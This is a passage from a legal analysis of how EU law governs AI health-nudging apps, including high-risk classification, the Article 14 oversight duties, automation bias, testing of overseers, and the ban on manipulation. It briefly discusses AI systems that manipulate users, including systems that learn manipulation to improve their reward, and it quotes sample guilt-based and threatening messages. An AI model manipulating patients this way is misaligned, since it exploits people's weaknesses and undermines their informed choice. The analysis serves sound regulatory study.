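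If regulators took the widest view on both points, almost any fitness tracker that tailors its messages could be high-risk. That would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that Annex III covers only a limited set of uses, so a narrower reading seems more likely. The Act also exempts sorting that is ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. But a company that markets an app for tailoring advice to the user's heart data would have trouble calling that feature ancillary.

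A wearable that detects mood can also be high-risk, because Annex III lists emotion recognition. The Commission's example is a smartwatch that uses signals such as voice or heart rate to tell whether its wearer is sad or bored, and suggests ways to feel better. The watch is high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result. Heise's *Brussels Orders Algorithms* predicts that this example will cause debate in the wearables industry.

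Pain and fatigue are physical states, so detecting them is not emotion recognition. Inferring mood from the content of typed messages isn't emotion recognition either, because the content isn't biometric, but inferring it from typing rhythm is. The smoking trial described earlier asked people to report their own stress, so it didn't involve emotion recognition. A version that inferred stress from heart rate would be a borderline case, since the Commission's lists of emotions and physical states don't include stress.

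Annex III has an exemption for systems that do only minor work, such as filing documents or preparing material for a human assessment. Most nudging systems won't qualify, because the exemption never applies to profiling, meaning automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's health, behaviour or interests. Tailoring messages to one person normally involves profiling. A provider can't get around this by putting the software that reads heartbeats and the software that writes messages in separate modules, because the Commission would assess the combination as a single system.

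An app that does more than nudge could fall under other entries in Annex III. One covers emergency triage, so it might apply to the heart-patient app if the app ranked reports of chest pain by urgency. Another covers setting prices or assessing risk for health insurance.

### One walking prompt in five products

Suppose five products all send the message "Time for a 20-minute walk."

| Product | Medical device? | AI system? | High-risk? |
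|---|---|---|---|
| Phone alarm set by the user | No | No | No |
| Wellness app that shows everyone the same tip | Unlikely | Only if AI writes or selects the tip | No |
| Wellness app that tailors on heart data | Depends on its purpose and claims | Yes, if it learns or infers | Probably, if it infers health categories from heart signals |
| AI coach that a doctor prescribes after a stroke | Yes, probably Class IIa or above | Yes | Yes, if Class IIa or above |
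| Medical reminder that follows only fixed rules | Yes, in a class that depends on its function | No | No |

The wellness app that tailors its prompts to heart data is the least certain case. It probably sorts people by health if it places wearers in a "poor heart health" group and sends them gentler prompts, but it may not if it only checks that the wearer's pulse has returned to normal before sending the prompt.

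Article 14 of the EU AI Act would apply to an AI coach but not to a fixed-rule reminder, even if both sent the same words to the same stroke patient. Marsfeldt and colleagues explain that software that uses only if-then rules isn't AI under the Act, even when it is a medical device. Adding machine learning or language processing would bring it under the Act.

The distinction makes some sense, because clinicians can read and test every fixed rule before launch. But a fixed rule can also prompt a breathless patient to walk, and will do so for every patient who meets its conditions. The MDR addresses this danger by requiring providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks. The distinction gives providers a reason to choose fixed rules over learned ones. Patients may lose little from that choice, because the trial evidence for learned tailoring is weak.

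### Why adding a reviewer doesn't help

Having a nurse approve each message does not keep a system out of the high-risk category under Annex III, because classification depends on the system's purpose. Software that sorts patients by heart rhythm has the same purpose whether or not a nurse checks the results. The European Commission accepts that human involvement can help to show that a system qualifies for the exemption for minor work, such as preparing material for a human assessment. But software that recommends a specific message for a specific patient does more than prepare material, and the rule on profiling would normally exclude it from the exemption anyway.

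Medical device rules work in a similar way. According to Marsfeldt and colleagues, software that supports treatment decisions is at least Class IIa even with human oversight, but meaningful review may keep it out of the higher classes, IIb and III.

Hiring a human reviewer does not end an AI system's high-risk status. Human oversight is one of the duties that follow from that status, along with duties on data, record-keeping and accuracy. If hiring a reviewer ended the status, it would also end the legal duty to keep the reviewer.

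### The dates, and what could still change

These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment of 8 July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the amendment's official number as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices. A wellness watch could therefore need human oversight eight months before a prescribed stroke coach does. A product that is high-risk on both grounds would presumably have to meet the earlier date.

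If a provider lawfully sold a system before the cut-off date, the duties apply to that system only after a significant change in its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, according to the European Commission.

The amendment could also affect the oversight duty itself. It tells the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where product laws such as the MDR already give equivalent protection, so that parts of the AI Act need not apply in full. The Commission may limit the application of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, including Article 14. The Commission cannot lower the overall level of protection, but some oversight rules for medical nudging could end up in the MDR instead.

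Another change narrows the term "safety component" to exclude features that only assist users or add convenience, unless their failure would endanger health. This could exempt walking tips built into the software of a larger device, such as a heart monitor. It doesn't exempt the heart-patient app, because the app is itself the device.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a bigger revision, to the MDR (COM(2025) 1023), which is still pending. Taylor Wessing reports that it would make device law the main framework for medical devices and limit how far the AI Act applies to them. Osborne Clarke says that proposed changes to how the MDR classifies software could alter which products need a notified body. The line between Class I and Class IIa could therefore move before Article 14 applies to any medical device.

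### What applies outside the high-risk tier

Systems outside the high-risk tier must still follow other rules. Under the Act's transparency duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI chatbot, and providers of generative AI must mark its output as artificial. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market had four more months to start marking. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation applies whatever a system's risk level, and the MDR still covers Class I devices and fixed-rule software with a medical purpose. Consumer law restricts advertising of prescription medicines to the public and bans hidden commercial influence, so a company couldn't use an app to secretly steer patients towards a sponsor's brand.

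The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, requires extra safeguards for health data. Marsfeldt and colleagues regard explicit consent as often the only reliable legal basis for a commercial health chatbot. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Such decisions are allowed in some cases, including with explicit consent, but the person can then usually ask for a human to intervene and can contest the outcome.

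Sending a nudge may well be a "decision" in this sense. In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023, the Court of Justice read the word broadly enough to include an automated credit score on which a lender relies heavily. It is harder to show that a nudge has a significant effect. Guidance from European data protection authorities suggests that targeted advertising usually has no such effect, but that it can, for instance when it exploits a person's known vulnerabilities. By that standard, a suggestion to take a walk would normally fall outside Article 22, because the recipient can ignore it.

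The case for covering advice about a missed dose of heart medicine is stronger. So is the case for covering a decision to send a walking prompt instead of alerting a nurse, since the same guidance treats decisions that affect access to health services as potentially significant. Hundreds of small nudges arguably have a significant effect together, but Article 22 refers to a single decision, and a ruling about credit scores does little to settle whether nudges can be counted together.

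Article 22 doesn't apply if a nurse really considers a message and has the power to change it, because the decision is then no longer solely automated. Clicking "approve" on everything in the queue would not be enough.

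## What Article 14 requires, clause by clause

Article 14 of the AI Act is mainly about the design of the system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR concerns individual decisions. The first four paragraphs of Article 14 require the provider to supply a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign people to oversee it. The heart-patient app can serve as a test case, assuming it is a medical device of Class IIa or above and therefore high-risk.

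No court has applied these duties, because they start in December 2027 at the earliest. There is also little official guidance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) announce separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers. For medical devices, the main document is MDCG 2025-6, a set of questions and answers from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG, 2025) and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Board. Representatives of all member states sit on both bodies, but the document isn't binding and doesn't give the Commission's official position.

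MDCG 2025-6 also supports Taylor Wessing's reading in the dispute over Class I, because it lists ordinary Class I devices as not high-risk under the rule for regulated products. Devices that a hospital makes for its own use aren't high-risk under that rule either, but a network that built the heart-patient app itself would struggle to avoid Article 14 this way. The MDR limits the exemption to devices that health institutions make and use only internally, and not on an industrial scale, and an app on 100,000 private phones is unlikely to meet those conditions.

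### Paragraphs 1 and 2: what oversight is for

Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system so that natural persons (human beings) can effectively oversee it while it is in use. A second AI model that screens the messages may be a sensible precaution, but it can't replace human oversight. Because the duty covers the whole period of use, the network's senior doctors can't satisfy it just by agreeing on rules before launch. Someone must also be able to watch the running app and change what it does.

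The Act doesn't define "effectively". *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats effectiveness as the standard for judging compliance with the whole article. If this is correct, a provider can't comply by supplying a dashboard that doesn't help people oversee the system.

Paragraph 1 mentions the dashboard only in general terms, as a "human-machine interface" tool. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, goes further in a non-binding guide to Article 14 and advises providers to adapt the information to each group of people. In one of its examples, a smart insulin pump, doctors get medical detail, technicians get technical detail, and patients get the kind of explanation a doctor would give at a check-up. For a cardiac nurse who oversees the heart-patient app, a list of patients who reported breathlessness this week and received a walking message anyway would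 be far more useful than the language model's error rate.

Under paragraph 2, oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. For example, a patient might type "tight chest since lunch" into the reply box, believing that a nurse is reading. A team that meets every week to raise the average step count is not carrying out this oversight, even if it uses the same dashboard.

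Paragraph 2 emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. MDCG accepts that manufacturers can treat human oversight as a risk-control measure. It ranks such measures by priority, with safe design and protective measures first, then alarms for remaining risks, then safety information.

The provider would first consider whether the language model should write about missed tablets at all. If the provider keeps the topic, an alert could pass difficult cases to a nurse. The last measure would be a line advising patients to check with their pharmacist. Having a nurse read every missed-dose message may therefore be an expensive way to address a danger that a simpler design would remove.

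More intervention isn't always safer. MDCG gives the example of a highly autonomous surgical device, which shouldn't let a person intervene during critical parts of an operation if that would put the patient at risk. The app has a milder version of this problem, because a nurse who halts the whole system over one bad walking tip also stops the tablet reminders that other patients rely on.

### Paragraph 3 and Article 26: what the provider and the hospital each do

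Paragraph 3 requires oversight that is commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The app's autonomy is high because no one checks its messages before they reach patients, who are recovering from heart disease at home. The risk depends on the message. An invitation to walk by the river is usually harmless, but a message about taking a blood thinner late may not be. Paragraph 3 does not require the same oversight for every output, so the provider can apply stricter measures to messages about medication.

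The provider can build measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the app could have a filter that blocks any message containing a dose, and the deployer could have a nurse phone anyone who reports chest pain. MDCG expects built-in limits that the system can't override. The provider must identify both kinds of measure before it sells the app, so it can't leave oversight entirely to the hospital.

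Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* text, deployers must use the system in line with the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The law firm Steptoe's overview, *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), also lists duties to monitor the system, ensure data quality and, if there is a risk, inform those concerned and suspend use.

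For the heart-patient app, competence means knowing about both heart disease and the app's weaknesses. Authority means that the nurse can switch off missed-dose messages at once, without persuading a manager or waiting for the software company. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) argues on ethical grounds that clinicians need real authority over what AI systems produce, and that technical oversight alone is not enough. Support presumably includes time, but Article 26 sets no limit on the number of patients or messages per overseer. McClune (2026) complains in *AI’s human in the loop means you* that nobody explains exactly who the required person is or how to enforce the requirement, which is a fair complaint at least about staffing.

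Deployers must carry out the provider's oversight measures, but Article 26(3), as reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 26*, lets them decide how to organise their own resources to do so. If the provider's instructions require a nurse to approve every message, the hospital has to arrange this, whatever Article 14 would otherwise require.

Paragraph 3 allows a provider to assign the deployer only measures that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out. A company that sells an app on its ability to send 200,000 messages a day will struggle to defend an instruction that hospital staff must read them all. A provider might still be tempted to write such an instruction, because it would shift the blame for bad messages to the hospital.

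### Paragraph 4: what the overseer must be able to do

Paragraph 4 lists five abilities, from (a) to (e), that the provider must give to overseers "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) requires that the person overseeing the system be able to understand its relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The nurse has to know that the app can count steps but can't detect breathlessness, though she doesn't have to understand the mathematics of a neural network. She should also know that the app will keep sending some messages to a patient who responds badly, because the designers set a minimum probability of sending one.

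Learning makes this harder, since the policy in March may differ from the one the nurse saw in her January training. MDCG regards monitoring after sale as key for systems that keep learning, and expects providers to tell deployers, notified bodies and, where necessary, patients about updates. Bird & Bird's *Navigating the interplay of MDR and AIA* explains that changes don't require a new assessment if the manufacturer defined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. To benefit from this, the app's provider would have to write down how far the policy may change, and the nurse could use the same limits to recognise unexpected behaviour.

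Point (b), on automation bias, raises problems of its own, which come up below.

Under point (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. AESIA recommends counterfactual explanations, which show what would have to change for the system to produce a different result. For the message at half past four, the explanation might be that it would not have included the tablet reminder if the woman had logged her dose. The timing is harder to explain, because whether the app sends a message is partly random. A nurse who looks for a medical reason for the timing may settle on one that had no effect on it.

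Point (d) covers the ability to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Point (e) covers the ability to intervene or to stop the system so that it halts in a safe state. For a messaging app, silence may not be a safe state, because it also stops reminders to take tablets.

### Must a person approve each message?

Most of the text suggests that points (d) and (e) don't require someone to approve each message. If they did, an app that sends 200,000 messages a day would hardly be possible.

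Paragraph 5 is the best evidence that Article 14 does not generally require a person to confirm a system's output before anyone acts on it. It covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. No other paragraph of Article 14 makes human confirmation a condition for acting, so paragraph 5 does not simply raise the number of checkers from one to two, even though it applies "in addition" to the other measures.

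The wording of paragraph 4 supports the same conclusion. The provider must enable overseers to override an output, which doesn't require them to decide on every one. A stop button and a power to reverse outputs also make most sense for a system that acts without prior approval. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion that using a human in the loop as a corrective is "not feasible in all cases". This is weaker evidence, because the Act doesn't repeat it.

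The argument for approval starts with the words "in any particular situation". The app sends each message as soon as it has written it, and the patient may read it within a minute. The nurse has no time to disregard or override the message, and she can't reverse it once the patient has read it, so in practice she can't use her power under point (d) for that message.

AESIA usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even at high volume. It does not particularly recommend a human on the loop, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. In its insulin pump example, a doctor validates or adjusts each dose before the patient gets it. But an insulin dose is a poor comparison for most nudges, since a wrong dose can harm whoever receives it, whereas a patient can ignore a suggestion to walk. The comparison fits advice about a missed heart tablet better.

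Point (d) can also have real force without making every message wait for approval, because a "situation" can be a patient's condition as well as a single message. When the 68-year-old woman rang on Friday about her breathing, the nurse could have decided not to use walking messages for her until a doctor had examined her. The app would need a switch for each patient and each topic that the nurse could reach quickly. An app with only one off-switch for all 100,000 patients would not satisfy point (d) on this reading, because stopping it for everyone isn't a decision about a particular situation.

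Article 14 therefore probably doesn't require a person to approve every message, but it may require approval for some. Under paragraph 2, the aim is to prevent harm, and paragraph 3 ties the measures to the risk. If a single message could cause serious and irreversible harm, the provider has to arrange for a person to approve it in advance or design the app never to send it. MDCG similarly expects designs that allow people to intervene in critical decisions. In the heart-patient app, a nurse therefore has to approve advice on missed doses unless the provider removes that advice. Monitoring and a switch for each patient should be enough for messages that encourage walking. A provider that plans to sell in Spain would be wise to record its reasons for departing from AESIA's advice.

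### Who oversees an app on the patient's own phone

Paragraph 4 is written for a system that the provider delivers to a deployer, which then assigns people to oversee it. This fits a hospital but not a patient with a phone, who isn't a deployer. Under the MDR, a "user" can be a health professional or a lay person, but MDCG points out that this term doesn't mean the same as "deployer" in the AI Act. So the woman of 68 is a user under the MDR, but she has no role in overseeing the app under the AI Act.

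| How the patient gets the app | Who is the deployer? | Who appoints the overseer? |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital supplies it as part of follow-up care | The hospital network | The network |
| A doctor recommends it, but the software company runs it | Possibly the company; probably not the doctor | Unclear |
| The patient downloads it from an app store | Possibly the company | The company, or nobody |

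When the hospital supplies the app, the hospital network has to appoint an overseer, even though patients use the app at home. A doctor who only recommends the app probably has no access to the system and couldn't pause a message.

The downloaded app is the hardest case. If the patient is the only user, there is no deployer, and Article 26 does not require anyone to appoint an overseer. But the company that provides the app may also be a deployer. If it runs the software on its own servers, decides what the app may send and can switch it off, it arguably uses the system under its own authority. The argument is weaker if the app runs entirely on the phone, because the company is then more like the maker of a blood pressure monitor sold for home use. The Commission's promised guidelines on deployers may settle this.

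The provider must make human oversight possible even when there is no deployer. Paragraph 1 applies to every high-risk system, and paragraph 3 allows the provider to rely on built-in measures alone, but those measures must enable a person to oversee the app. If no hospital is involved, that person has to be the patient or someone on the provider's staff. In AESIA's insulin pump example, patients at home receive training, but a doctor still validates the doses.

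In the meantime, the MDR gives patients some protection by requiring manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use and to consider what users know, as MDCG explains. That should make the app less confusing for patients, but it doesn't require anyone to monitor the messages. The AI Act is thus clearer about oversight staff where a hospital already employs them than it is for people who downloaded the app and may have no nurse to call.

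### What a duty about automation bias can mean

Point (b) requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act names no other, not even algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

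The duty in point (b) also covers only the people assigned to oversee the system. It does not cover patients, who can rely on the system too much as well, for example by taking a late tablet just because the app suggested it.

The easiest way to comply with point (b) would be to add a sentence to the manual warning nurses that they may trust the app too much. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will do nothing more. They argue that because Article 14 demands effective oversight, point (b) requires measures that make over-reliance less likely. The argument is reasonable, but it goes beyond the Act's wording, which mentions only awareness. A lighter workload, for example, may reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it.

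Laux and Ruschemeier's criticism of how the Act divides responsibility is more convincing. Point (b) addresses the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. But automation bias also depends on tiredness, workload, training and whether people have to answer for their decisions, and the hospital controls most of these. They therefore read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that the training and support a hospital owes its overseers include help against automation bias. On this reading, a network that left one pharmacist to watch 100,000 patients could break the law even if the provider's dashboard was excellent.

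The duty could also lead providers to design interfaces that encourage nurses to reject the app's suggestions too readily, in order to avoid blame for over-reliance. A patient may then miss a tablet because a nurse blocked a good reminder. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act may treat such errors as more acceptable because a human made the decision.

Proving a breach would be difficult. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad approval doesn't show automation bias, because the nurse may just have made a mistake. An experiment that recreated her working conditions would probably cost too much. For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on experts who examine the records, including when people made their decisions. If the log showed that a nurse had approved 300 messages in 20 minutes, or one every four seconds, and edited none, an expert would have some evidence of automation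 bias. Deployers must keep logs for at least six months, according to INNOQ's *Article 26 — Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, so the logs might be gone if a patient complained a year later.

The expert would also have to know which messages were wrong. Cardiologists might disagree about whether to encourage a woman whose step count has fallen for three days. The right answer could depend on facts that neither the app nor the nurse had at the time.

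A hospital that meets these duties can still have a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the SCHUFA ruling that a decision can count as automated under that article even when the provider and deployer have met all the AI Act's requirements on automation bias. In an earlier joint opinion on the proposed Act, the European data protection authorities were more optimistic that qualified human oversight could ensure compliance with Article 22.

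### Checklists, tests and the unfinished standard

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to check whether oversight meets the legal requirements. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the overseer is trained, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. The checklist is quick, but a hospital could pass it without ever having caught a bad message. An empirical test measures whether overseers notice faulty outputs and respond correctly.

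For such tests, AESIA describes a "forced error" mode in which the system makes deliberate mistakes. AESIA would allow it only in test environments, because a planted error could do harm in real use. Suppose the provider hides 50 unsuitable messages among 2,000 and a nurse catches 40 of them. Her detection rate is 80%, but with so few planted errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%. Another nurse might do worse at the end of a night shift. The Act doesn't set a minimum detection rate.

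If the overseer watches a dashboard instead of reading messages, the test would have to measure how long it takes someone to halt the app after a fault. The provider could simulate a faulty update and time the response. If the app sends 200,000 messages spread evenly over a day, 50,000 would go out during a six-hour delay.

Empirical tests need people who know how to run them, and the results from one hospital may not apply to another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them. Langer and colleagues say they might be repeated after software updates or staff changes, but an app that learns from every response changes all the time. They suggest starting with a checklist and adding an empirical test if the results aren't clear enough. That seems reasonable for low-risk messages. For advice on medication, a perfect checklist would be a poor reason to skip the test, because a badly run service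 can still meet every item on it.

Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best possible. A European standard is in preparation, but its scope has changed several times. Serbia's standards institute, ISS (2025), recorded an early plan to cover logging, transparency and human oversight in one document. By March 2026, transparency and oversight shared a separate part, according to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The current draft, prEN 18229-3, covers only human oversight. Germany's standards institute, DIN, published it as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and accepted public comments until 7 October.

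The draft still has to become a final standard, and its main legal effect begins only when the EU's Official Journal cites it. After that, providers that follow it are presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) explains this presumption for a related standard on quality management.

DIN's published table of contents bears on the approval question because it divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert and continuous monitoring. It lists a requirement to block unreviewed outputs only under remote biometric identification, which fits the narrow reading of paragraph 5. The draft also has separate sections on awareness of automation bias and on testing for it, so the drafters seem to want more than a warning in the manual.

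Another section covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The app's provider would have trouble relying on it, because holding a message until a nurse has read it is technically easy, even though finding enough nurses is difficult.

A complainant objected that the public can't see the agendas and minutes of the committee that writes these standards, and the European Ombudsman called the issues significant because harmonised standards form part of EU law. The draft costs at least €105.20. According to DIN, it is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market and isn't specific to any sector, so a hospital is unlikely to learn from it how many heart patients one nurse can safely oversee.

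## Where a nudge becomes manipulation

A nurse has to know what she is looking for before a hospital can decide how many messages she should check. Manipulation is harder to recognise than a wrong dose, because a manipulative message can be polite, medically correct and good for the patient's heart.

Suppose the heart-patient app is meant to get a man to walk this afternoon. "You have taken 1,200 steps today" only informs him. "Regular walking lowers your risk of another heart attack" tries to persuade him by giving a reason he can weigh and reject. "It's four o'clock, your usual time. Will you walk now or after dinner?" is a nudge that gives no reason. It works through its timing and by asking only when he will walk. "Think what another heart attack would do to your wife" probably manipulates him, because it works by making him feel frightened and guilty.

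*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons that a person consciously evaluates, from manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or uses emotional and cognitive weaknesses to bypass that evaluation. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, persuasion may appeal to feelings as well as reason, provided that the information is accurate and the system's aims are open. For example, a doctor who tells a patient that she is worried about him is appealing to emotion without manipulating him.

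The same influence can be both a nudge and manipulation, because a nudge is defined by leaving a person's options and incentives unchanged, while manipulation is defined by how the influence works. The message about the man's wife removes no option and can be ignored without penalty, so it also fits the usual definition of a nudge. Yeung (2017), in *'Hypernudge'*, separates two criticisms of nudges. The first is that their designers may have bad motives. The second is that many nudges exploit mental shortcuts, and so bypass a person's reasoning even when the motive is good. Wanting to prevent heart attacks addresses the first criticism but not the second.

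Shang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical dimensions of healthcare nudges*, reviewed 23 studies and found a general preference for nudges that prompt reflection over those that work automatically, such as defaults. Autonomy came up in 22 of the studies and the risk of harm in only one. Most of the studies were conceptual, so these counts reflect what ethicists worry about, not how often nudges cause harm. The lack of attention to harm is a problem because whether manipulation is illegal under the AI Act often depends on harm.

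### Testing the line on pairs of messages

Marsfeldt and colleagues pair acceptable nudges for stroke survivors with versions they consider manipulative. The table below gives five of their pairs, with the acceptable nudges paraphrased and a note on what changes.

| Acceptable nudge | Manipulative version | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A reminder that asks whether the patient wants to begin hand exercises now or later | "Start your hand exercises now or your recovery will fail." | A false threat replaces a choice |
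| A reminder that gives the rehab plan as the reason for today's exercises | "You should do your exercises now." | The reason is missing |
| A statement that medication helps recovery | "Taking your medication ensures you will never have another stroke." | A modest claim becomes a false promise |
| An offer of a shorter session for a patient who feels tired | "If you skip exercises, you are failing your family." | Guilt replaces an easier option |
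| An invitation to walk that mentions the patient's own goal of a daily walk | "You should be walking 10,000 steps a day, get going." | Someone else's target replaces the patient's |

An overseer can catch the false threat and the false promise by checking them against medical facts. The message about failing one's family is the clearest example of exploiting a weakness. It matches what *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulation by language models, calls emotional blackmail, which includes implying that a refusal will harm family members. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also counts a message as an appeal to guilt if it makes people feel that they are behaving badly by not doing something.

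The other two pairs are less convincing. "You should do your exercises now" is curt, but a physiotherapist might say it often, and it neither deceives the patient nor exploits a weakness. The order to walk 10,000 steps is much the same. An overseer who treated bossiness as manipulation would block many harmless messages and might still approve a warm one that works through guilt.

True statements can mislead too, as the Court of Justice has held in consumer law. Suppose an app sends the message "Most patients in your group walked today" only on days when most of them did. Every message is accurate, but the patient will get the wrong idea of what is normal.

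The wording of a message doesn't always show whether it is manipulative. "Your grandson is hoping you'll manage the park on Saturday" is a kind reminder if the patient gave that as her reason for getting fit. The same sentence exploits her love for him if the app picked the grandson out of something she typed when she was upset, and keeps mentioning him because it gets her moving. To tell which it is, the nurse would need to know where the sentence came from.

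### What the AI Act bans

Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains that the ban in Article 5 has been in force since 2 February 2025 and applies whatever a system's risk level. Fines can reach €35 million or, for companies, 7% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Partly because the fines are so high, the European Commission wants authorities to read the ban narrowly, though its guidelines aren't binding.

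| | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | Uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Materially distorts it by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | Materially distorts it |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

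All the conditions in a column must hold, and there must be a plausible causal link between them.

Subliminal techniques work below awareness, for example through images shown too briefly to notice. Deceptive techniques use false or misleading information. The European Commission doesn't require anyone to have planned the manipulation for a technique to count as "purposefully manipulative". A system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they improve its reward. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

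Patients may be manipulated in the legal sense even if they recognise the technique. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble, covers techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who recognised manipulative design said it still influenced them. Adding "We send these to motivate you" under each message would therefore not be a complete defence.

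A material distortion substantially reduces someone's ability to make an informed decision, which includes understanding the options, their risks and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Authorities normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, but for closely tailored messages the European Commission lets them consider one specific person instead. This matters for health nudges because an appeal to guilt that has little effect on most heart patients could strongly affect one who is depressed.

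Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, but its list of vulnerabilities is closed. Disability is on the list and includes long-term mental impairments, so lasting depression could qualify. Loneliness doesn't qualify, although exploiting it may breach Article 5(1)(a). A recent heart attack isn't on the list as such.

The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Three of the Commission's examples come from health:

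- A well-being chatbot exploits users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise excessively without rest or water. If a heart attack or another serious health problem is reasonably likely, the chatbot breaks the ban, even if its provider only wanted people to live healthily.
- A therapeutic chatbot exploits the limited intellectual capacities of people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. This illustrates the exploitation that Article 5(1)(b) covers.
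- A chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't apply, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

In its smoking example, the European Commission says the chatbot makes no hidden attempts to influence people's decisions beyond promoting healthy habits, but the subliminal techniques it uses are hidden by definition. On most accounts the chatbot manipulates its users, and it is legal under Article 5 only because it is unlikely to cause significant harm.

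The message inviting a breathless woman to walk by the river could seriously harm her, but it doesn't manipulate her, so Article 5 doesn't ban it either. An overseer who looked only for banned manipulation would let both messages through. An overseer's job under Article 14 also covers dangers that have nothing to do with manipulation.

### How far recital 29 protects treatment

According to *Recital 29*, the bans leave lawful medical care alone, including physical rehabilitation and therapy for mental illness. The recital requires these practices to follow the law and medical standards, "for example explicit consent".

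A provider could read this broadly and argue that, because cardiac rehabilitation is physical rehabilitation and the hospital supplies the app, anything that gets patients moving is treatment. *The therapeutic caveat*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, warned that companies might make this kind of argument, stretching the undefined term "therapeutic purposes" to cover products built to keep people engaged. It also warned that a company might claim the exemption for a self-certified Class I device, though it described such a system as very unlikely to qualify for that class.

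The essay was about an earlier draft, which exempted systems for "approved therapeutic purposes" if patients had given specific informed consent. The adopted text omits the word "approved", which makes it looser in one respect, but it protects only practices that are lawful and meet medical standards. Although this is partly circular, it suggests a usable test, which is whether a clinician could defend doing the same thing in person. A cardiologist who kept telling a depressed patient that he was letting his children down would struggle to defend that as good care.

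The generous reading has other problems. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. The European Commission also treats explicit consent as a condition for using subliminal techniques in treatment, although the recital gives consent only as an example. A patient's agreement to get reminders doesn't cover those techniques. An app that someone downloads to feel fitter is probably not medical treatment.

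The dispute may matter less than it seems. Article 5 doesn't apply to a manipulative technique that is unlikely to cause significant harm, so the provider doesn't need the recital. A technique that is likely to cause such harm will rarely meet medical standards. The exceptions are treatments that cause serious distress for a good medical reason, such as exposure therapy, in which patients face what they fear. Messages about walking and taking tablets aren't normally among them.

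### Nudges that follow the patient

So far the test has been whether a single message is acceptable. Yeung coined "hypernudge" for ongoing influence, and explains it by comparing a speed hump with Google Maps. A speed hump slows every driver in the same way, even an ambulance driver. If a driver ignores a direction from Google Maps, the app gives a new one based on the car's position and the traffic.

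In Yeung's account, data keeps reshaping a hypernudge in three ways. A person's behaviour changes what that person sees next, the company receives data that it can store and reuse, and trends across the population change what each person sees. When a patient skips a walk, the heart-patient app may change her next message, the provider may keep the record for its next product, and the policy may shift for other patients too.

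Yeung calls such nudges extraordinarily powerful. The average effects in the health trials don't support that, since daily nudges in Singapore were associated with only about 2% more steps. But her main examples were Google and Facebook, and a nudge with a small average effect can still have a large effect on a few people.

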